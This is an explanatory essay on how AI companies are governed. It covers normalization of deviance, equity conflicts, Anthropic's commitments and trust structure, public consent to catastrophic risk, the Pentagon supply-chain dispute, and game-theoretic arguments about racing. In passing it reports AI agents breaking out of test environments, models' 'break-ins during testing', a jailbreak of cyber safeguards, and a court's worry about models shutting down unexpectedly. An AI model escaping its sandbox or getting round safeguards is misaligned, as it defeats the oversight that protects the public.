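To drop a written promise, a company has to delete it from a document. Its values can also drift while the document stays the same, and then there is no announcement to examine.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply an idea from studies of industrial accidents. Normalization of deviance occurs when people break a safety norm, nothing goes wrong, and the violation gradually becomes normal practice.

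The idea comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had openly documented damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. By January 1986 the burden of proof had shifted from the managers to the engineers, who had to prove that a launch in freezing weather was unsafe in order to delay it. The managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and NASA overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

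Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI companies. Competition makes safety work feel like an obstacle, each uneventful release seems to justify the next, and warnings may not reach the people who decide. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did a lot of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too.

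Barkett and colleagues chose disasters with unusually good records, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Their evidence about AI companies is mostly public, so it can't show how the companies' staff interpret warnings. But OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking out of test environments two months before the attack on Hugging Face, which is uncomfortably like the damaged seals.

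### Shares and the people who hold them

Many employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, so arguing for a costly delay goes against their own financial interest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, discussed this openly in November 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. A reader asked why he would take shares when his own evaluation might one day suggest that further training was unsafe.

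Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and greater for the company's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. He weighed it against the good he could do by giving money away, as well as security, freedom and perhaps having children. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

Another Anthropic employee replied that their shares hardly affected their decisions, compared with friends, status and the wish not to upset colleagues. Critics answered that people often don't notice when money sways them, and that even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. This point is especially strong at a company that finds the results of its own tests for biological danger ambiguous.

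Pledging shares to charity only partly helps, since someone who plans to give away a fortune still wants it to be large. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would help more, but paying them less would give researchers who care about money a reason to work on making models more capable instead. An employee with shares may also be more persuasive when arguing for a delay, because everyone can see that they would lose money too.

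Companies also change when people leave. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and so did Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence. He complained in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic. Each such departure leaves fewer people at the old company to object to the next change.

Anthropic has benefited from this, and some of its staff have resigned on principle before. One employee has publicly said they would quit over, among other things, a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy. This is a useful check against the company breaking the policy, but less useful against the company rewriting it.

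### What Anthropic says it gave up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weaker scaling policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Anthropic had also told Congress that its models' break-ins during testing were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later walked back.

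Amodei replied the same week with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, its clash with the Pentagon, and its recent contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He called the purchases of computing power ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

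Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had substantial downsides, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Some of the claims are easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models | The date of general release | When the models were ready, and how much lead the delay cost |
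| Its biological safeguards are unusually strict | What the models refuse to answer | How serious the blocked attempts at misuse were |
| It supported SB 53 and wanted a stronger version | Its public statements | What it asked for in private |
| It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Its published rules | How much revenue it lost |

Anthropic also publishes safety goals and keeps an archive of old ones. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards, ahead of a January deadline. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic changed the goal, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it.

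### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic judged this insufficient because the law permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its board. A company belonging to the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, so investors can buy a large share of Anthropic without being able to outvote its founders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's public purpose could lead some investors to value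 the stock less.

The structure protects Anthropic from its shareholders better than from its founders, who by Mowshowitz's reading can overrule the Trust together with employees. Outsiders can verify the voting rules, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks lawsuits. But the trustees have never publicly had to stop a profitable model, so outsiders don't know whether they would use their power to do it.

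Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic told investors its business would lose to rivals unless AI speeds up its own development. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But a month later it delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

### Whether influence needs money

Amodei's main defence is that a company needs money to train frontier models, and needs frontier models to have much influence on other companies. This argument has some merit. A small laboratory that had kept every promise made in 2023 would never have built Mythos Preview, so it could not have chosen to withhold it.

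The same argument for preserving influence can justify almost any concession, including taking Gulf money, weakening a promise to pause, and whatever compromise comes next. Influence is worth having only if the company will at some point use it even when that means losing money or its lead. If its account of the Mythos delay is right, Anthropic has done so several times, but it has also removed the clearest rule about when it would have to.

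How much a company must concede also depends on how far ahead it needs to be. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". In November Amodei wrote in a footnote that his strategy still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and still have some influence, which would make it easier to keep a promise that meant losing first place.

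## Who is entitled to build, and who to refuse

Even if Anthropic kept every promise and its models never hurt anyone, people could still complain that it had risked their lives without asking them. Suppose a company stores explosives under a block of flats and they never go off. The residents were lucky, but the company still made a decision that was theirs to make. This complaint is awkward for anyone who builds AI to protect democracy, because democratic values include a public say over major decisions.

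Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who now works on Claude's character, made the complaint about Anthropic as he was joining it in 2025. He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future at 10 per cent or more. He wrote that no private company should be able to "impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive, and that a wiser and better-coordinated world wouldn't let any company try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

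He joined because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm in the world as it is. He could think that and still want a rule that stops every company. But if Anthropic only reduces the risk, the people exposed to it haven't agreed to the risk that remains. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because waiting would be worse and there is nobody to ask. Anthropic can also argue that waiting would be worse, but it could ask the public.

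### What people say when someone asks

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

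Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, the second condition, public support, would keep the ban in place if most people still disliked the idea. Masley's worry about majorities that block other people's mosques would then apply. Carlsmith supported the right kind of global prohibition but hadn't signed, because he first wanted to work out what sort of public support a safe technology should need, especially if that requirement went beyond ordinary democratic decisions.

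Polls are the cheapest way to find out what the public wants. The Future of Life Institute ran one around the time of the statement. Gallup ran another with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to win the technological competition with China. The Institute and the Project probably hoped for different results. The Pew Research Center asked people whom they trusted.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
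|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should the development of superhuman AI proceed? | 64% said not before proof that it is safe and controllable, or never; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% chose rules; 9% chose speed |
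| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | How much confidence do you have in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly? | 62% had little or none in the government; 59% had little or none in companies |

(The questions are paraphrased.) The institute's question is easy to agree with, since few people would ask for a superhuman system that nobody had shown to be safe. Gallup's is better because it includes a downside. But it leaves out the possibility that China might get ahead, and most people in the same survey said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. People who want both safety rules and a lead haven't told developers what to do when the two conflict.

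All three polls were also taken before the break-ins of summer 2026, and none included anyone outside the United States. They are good evidence that the American public hasn't demanded a race, but weaker evidence that it would vote for a ban once politicians had argued about its downsides.

### Whether a law could give permission

Nobody asks for every resident's consent before a chemical plant opens or an airline starts flying over a town. If each person could veto each risk, nobody could drive a car. The law takes the place of individual consent. Officials whom voters can remove decide how much risk is acceptable, inspectors who don't work for the company check the risk, victims can sue, and the public can change the rules if they turn out badly.

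The risk that Carlsmith describes is far beyond what such laws normally allow. Since 1986 American nuclear regulators have aimed to keep a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident below a thousandth of their risk of dying in any other accident, which is about 1 in 2 million per year. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 20 years is 1 in 200 per year, or 10,000 times as high. Carlsmith's figure is a personal judgement, whereas the regulators can use engineering models, but even if his figure were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit for a reactor.

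Two of the usual protections, lawsuits and voting for better rules, would also be useless after human extinction. Developers would therefore need permission before building superintelligence, based on stronger evidence than legislators need for an ordinary product.

A developer could reply that elected US officials have already given permission. No federal law forbids training a frontier model, and the president has told the companies to press ahead. This reply deserves more weight than people who make the consent objection usually give it, because Trump, unlike Carlsmith, was elected. But failing to forbid something isn't approving it, and AI companies have lobbied against some of the rules that would have required a decision.

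Restraint also affects people who haven't agreed to it. A cancer patient might reasonably object to waiting ten years for a drug that AI could have found in two. Most people would say that endangering someone wrongs them more than failing to invent their medicine does, and I think they would be right.

A government that forbids others to develop transformative AI does more than fail to help, so a ban needs public authority too.

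Most of the people at risk also have no say in American law, because only about 4 per cent of the world's population lives in the United States. Australians and New Zealanders were in a similar position when France tested nuclear weapons in the air over the Pacific. They were exposed to the fallout but couldn't vote in French elections, so in 1973 their governments took France to the International Court of Justice. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and went on testing, but in 1974 it announced that it would move its tests underground.

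Countries could share the decision through a treaty, but the main AI powers would need to take part. Goldstein notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's June analysis of how developers might slow down together. A treaty would also raise a problem for liberals, since China's government could agree to a risk on behalf of 1.4 billion people who have never been able to vote it out. The government's signature would still be useful because it would bind Chinese developers, but it would be a poor substitute for the Chinese public's consent.

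National legislation would therefore answer much of the consent objection in the country that passes it, but only part of it abroad. It would still answer far more of the objection than a company can by relying on its own moral judgment.

### The June order

Governments can sometimes act quickly. A Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

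According to Anthropic's account, as summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the reason was the government's worry about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control laws, which govern transfers of sensitive technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stretched them to cover merely using a model. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day with extra safeguards, which sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after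 a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce.

So an elected government can stop a frontier model within hours, and a company that disagrees will obey. This is some comfort to anyone who wants the public to control AI. But the government used a law that Congress had written for something else, and gave the public little explanation. Officials could use the same power against a company they dislike, so supporters of public control should want the government to have to publish its reasons for stopping a model and allow them to be challenged.

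### The uses that Anthropic refused

In June the government wanted Anthropic to restrict its models more. In February it had punished the company for restricting them too much.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of that dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

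In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly because the law wasn't written with AI in mind. American agencies, for example, can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed accounts of private lives. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

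On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

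Anthropic refused on 26 February, saying it could not agree "in good conscience". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. A spokesman said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If that was true, the two sides were fighting over who would set the limits, and neither would rely on the other's word.

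### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, and by then its lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, telling it "we are very close here". Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", but she said the department was free to choose its own supplier.

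On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rested on a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive was necessary. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but the judges noted that it shapes each new version through training and that the department would need new versions. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

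Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That is a real danger, and a general would be foolish to ignore it. But the majority defines a supply chain risk so broadly that a developer might qualify as one for training its model to refuse to help with a coup.

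Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| Government action | Court decision | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled against it | Blocked |
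| Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled against it | Blocked |
| Designation under the narrower law | Lin set it aside | No longer in effect |
| Designation under the 2018 law | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 | In force |

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported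 in September that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

### Whether a company may refuse an elected government

Hegseth said the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in April, as the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks it can't become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

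One detail in Lin's order supports his case. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If a missile is on its way, requiring that call is quite close to having a veto. Voters also can't repeal a bad rule in a private contract, whereas they can elect a Congress that will repeal a bad law.

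Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, argues that engineers wrongly assume their technical genius gives them political wisdom. He thinks restricting AI in America only helps the Chinese Communist Party. Palantir sells software to the military, so he has an interest in the answer, but he is right that knowing how to build a model doesn't qualify anyone to govern.

Sankar wants Silicon Valley to defer to elected leaders about how to use AI. The argument for deference works better against Amodei's objection to lawful surveillance, which was mostly political, than against his refusal over autonomous weapons. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for those weapons, which is a technical judgement, like an engineer saying that a bridge won't hold a tank. But if technical skill gives a company no authority to refuse the army, it also gives the company no authority to risk everyone's lives by building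 superintelligence. Someone who takes Sankar's principle seriously would want Silicon Valley to defer to elected leaders about whether to build AI as well as how to use it.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that winning an election doesn't entitle a government to everything it wants. Courts, newspapers and private businesses are supposed to be able to refuse it, and these limits on state power are part of what liberals mean by freedom. "All lawful uses" also sounds safer than it is, because the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and in secret work they may be the only ones. People with very different politics accepted some version of this argument. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees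 of OpenAI and Google.

Suppose another AI company won't let the tax office use its model to catch tax evaders, because the owner thinks taxation is theft. Anthropic's supporters would dislike this refusal, but the company should be free to make it, and the tax office should be free to buy a different model. It would be wrong for the government to try to ruin the company, or for the company to take the contract and secretly make its model overlook evaders. Anthropic refused openly and offered to help its customer leave, and Hegseth could have ended the matter by accepting that offer.

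A company can refuse a government without overruling the voters only while the government has other suppliers. If one company owned the only superintelligent system, its refusal would overrule them, and the government would have good reason to take control of it. So a company that wants to keep its right to refuse has a reason not to get too far ahead of its competitors.

Refusing to sell is also different from building. Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance left the department about where it would have been without Anthropic, but training a more dangerous model may put at risk people who have never heard of the company. A company can therefore have the right to refuse an elected government without having the right to build whatever it likes. It would be odd for Anthropic to insist on its right to refuse while resisting a law that limited what it could build.

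### Whether the leading company should set the pace

Amodei's September essay proposed limiting AI development through outside evaluators in every frontier company, common rules for developers in democracies, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, more so than Altman or Musk. But Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, and in Karpf's view its proposals would all benefit the company and could all change once they hindered it.

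Karpf's best example is the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can fine the banks. Without that government backing, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one.

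Events that autumn gave his view some support. METR's team got access to Anthropic and published an estimate that outsiders badly needed, which a captured auditor probably wouldn't have done. But METR had that access only because Anthropic allowed it, and Anthropic decided which evidence METR had to leave out.

Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since he also complains that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's testing practices on everyone. A rule that suits the leading company may still be good, and companies that are behind have their own reasons to want the leader to slow down. In November Anthropic also delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which is hard to explain as a way of getting ahead.

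Karpf would rather have public officials do the work. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. That wouldn't require waiting for Congress, but liability mostly works after the harm has happened. For the worst risks, officials would need the power to inspect a model and stop it before it does harm. Anthropic has information they would need and should share it, but it shouldn't choose the inspectors or be able to dismiss them.

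## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

Joe Carlsmith doesn't think the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk of building it with today's knowledge. In his view, the only viable excuse for a developer is that someone else might build it instead. Anthropic's "calculated bet" is an excuse of this kind, and so was Truman's reason for building the hydrogen bomb. In full, this counterfactual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

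1. If this developer doesn't build the system, another one will.
2. The other developer's system will arrive about as soon and do at least as much harm.
3. An act that makes the world no worse isn't wrong.
4. So it isn't wrong for this developer to build the system.

The second premise covers several different situations. If the same system would arrive on the same day anyway, building it changes nothing, so the argument permits a developer to build it but gives no reason to. If the rival's system would arrive a few months later, building does some harm because the world loses those months, and the developer needs a benefit to justify that loss. If the rival is more reckless or more tyrannical, the developer might even have a duty to build, but a developer is badly placed to judge a competitor fairly.

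Anthropic relies mostly on the claim that a rival would do more harm. Often the only evidence people offer is that other companies are close behind. This supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that those companies would do more harm or that the months lost by not holding back don't matter. Amodei himself thinks extra time would now help a great deal.

### The weapons scientist's excuse

The argument is much older than AI. Christensen notes in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, used a version of it to defend arms sales, and that Prince Charles allegedly did the same after appearing at an arms fair in Dubai.

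The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks his country shouldn't do this research but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply reply that some jobs are wrong in themselves. But he points out that someone would always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so the excuse would cover almost any crime.

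Glover doesn't think it helps to give the obvious reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. A fair description of the scientist's choice must include that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job, and if every scientist in that position accepted, nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then find that the others hadn't.

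Glover makes a stronger case for refusing by looking at side effects. The scientist could do something more useful with his time, while the other applicants might not if they didn't get the job. If he refused on principle, the work might become less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects might be negligible for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers, but they would matter a great deal for someone like Bertrand Russell. A frontier developer is much closer to Russell, because newspapers everywhere would report that it had stopped, and its researchers could find plenty of other useful work.

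Some harms are also too small to notice one at a time. Glover imagines a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one plate, so each has plainly robbed someone. A week later, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, everyone who contributes is responsible for a share of it. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which an act makes things worse overall if enough people do it, yet it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does.

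One developer is enough to create superintelligence, but the others can still affect how soon it arrives. If five companies together bring it forward by two years, none of them can claim that its own share is zero. They also don't compete for a single vacancy, as the scientist does. When he turns down the job, someone else fills it and the amount of weapons research stays the same. When Anthropic entered the field, no one had to leave, so there was one more developer buying chips and putting pressure on the rest.

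Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover discusses a principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but rejects the principle, because their refusal to take part may harm others. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Glover thinks a traveller who refused for the sake of his own integrity would be valuing it above nineteen lives.

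Amodei would probably see some of his own position in this. But unlike the traveller, who knows what the soldiers will do if he refuses, an AI developer has to guess what its rivals will do, and they have to guess what it will do.

### An excuse that every competitor can use

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Some of its staff later left over their own worries and founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI as a rival to both OpenAI and Google. Each group could say that powerful AI was coming anyway and that its own company would handle it better. But each new company also added a competitor, which made it more likely that someone would build powerful AI anyway.

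Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's 1975 essay, raises a related worry. If people generally believed that a harmful act was fine as long as it made no difference, they would use bad arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover replies that a moral view can be correct even if it is better to keep quiet about it. AI companies can't use that reply, because they make the argument to governments, investors and the public, and their rivals hear it too.

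Governments can make this argument too. If American officials say they must race because China will, Chinese officials can say the same about America, and both predictions may come true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that this reasoning could make racing a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races gives its rival a reason to fear defeat and may also convince it that mutual restraint is impossible.

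Still, Carlsmith thinks some developers would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't count on others to match its restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects could never have afforded to train a frontier model, but one that can is enough for the technology to be built anyway.

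### When a 10 per cent risk looks worth taking

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds superintelligence because a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it seems better than a 20 per cent chance that China builds it instead. A large enough danger to American democracy would reverse this decision, as would other facts. All rows of the table after the first are invented.

| Added fact | Risk if America builds now | Risk if it holds back |
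|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Even if America keeps control, building brings a 15% chance of a ruinous war | 23.5% | 20% |
| Hurry raises the chance of losing control to 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Inspections cut the chance that China builds to 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Waiting a year cuts the chance of losing control to 4%, but China has a 5% chance of building first | 10% | 8.8% |

Katzke and Futerman think that racing itself creates both the risk of war and the hurry. If superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival has good reason to attack the data centres before anyone finishes the system. The original example has only two options, building now and not building, but the last row shows that a country determined to build eventually may still do better by waiting.

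The example also treats Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control, which might kill everyone. Suppose losing control is *w* times as bad. Building then has an expected harm of 0.1*w*. If America holds back and a Chinese project would have the same 10 per cent chance of losing control, the expected harm is 0.2 × (0.1*w* + 0.9), or 0.02*w* + 0.18. Holding back is better once *w* is more than 2.25, so someone who thinks losing control is three times as bad as Chinese dominance should hold back.

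But that result depends on how careful China would be. If its project had a 50 per cent chance of losing control, the expected loss from holding back would be 0.1*w* + 0.1, which is more than the 0.1*w* from building, however bad extinction is. So if a rival is reckless enough, building can be justified even to someone who fears extinction above everything else. A developer who relies on this argument therefore needs good evidence that its rival is that much worse.

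### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

So far this section has treated China's decision as a fixed probability, but China is also deciding what to do about America. People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of this view, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better whether the rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

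Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Their payoffs, from one country's point of view, are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table, read in the usual order, gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. That would make holding back the best reply to a racing rival, which contradicts their text, so the two numbers must be the wrong way round.)

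If its rival holds back, a country gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If its rival races, it gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these payoffs, a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, as long as it puts *p* above 1/9.

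That is a striking result, but it comes from numbers that Katzke and Futerman chose to illustrate a type of game. They say that a country's worst outcome is to be at the mercy of an adversary, yet their payoff for it is only one point lower than the payoff for a race. If that payoff were −10 instead of 0, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but it would require much more trust, because *p* would have to be more than 11/19, or about 58 per cent.

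Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the prisoner's dilemma less bleak by changing two payoffs. They lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these payoffs, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country would race unless it was certain that its rival would hold back.

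Their case for restraint also depends on their claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 60 per cent chance of holding back if the country does, but only a 10 per cent chance if the country races. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.2. How a rival responds to restraint therefore matters at least as much as the exact payoffs.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that America and China will race even though both know the technology is unsafe, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Sharing the risk with Chinese people doesn't make it any smaller for Americans, though governments may well be tempted to think as if it did. Racing makes sense only if losing is nearly as bad as extinction, or if the rival will race regardless.

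In these games, each side chooses once between two options, whereas a real country could slow down a little, watch what its rival does, and adjust. The games also give each country a single set of payoffs, although the people who decide whether to race may gain more from winning than everyone else does. The two sides may also be playing different games. If American leaders feared losing control and China's leaders thought the danger was exaggerated, the Americans would face a trust dilemma and the Chinese a prisoner's dilemma, and American restraint wouldn't be enough to stop China from racing.

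### More rivals and more information

Both games have only two players, but *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level.

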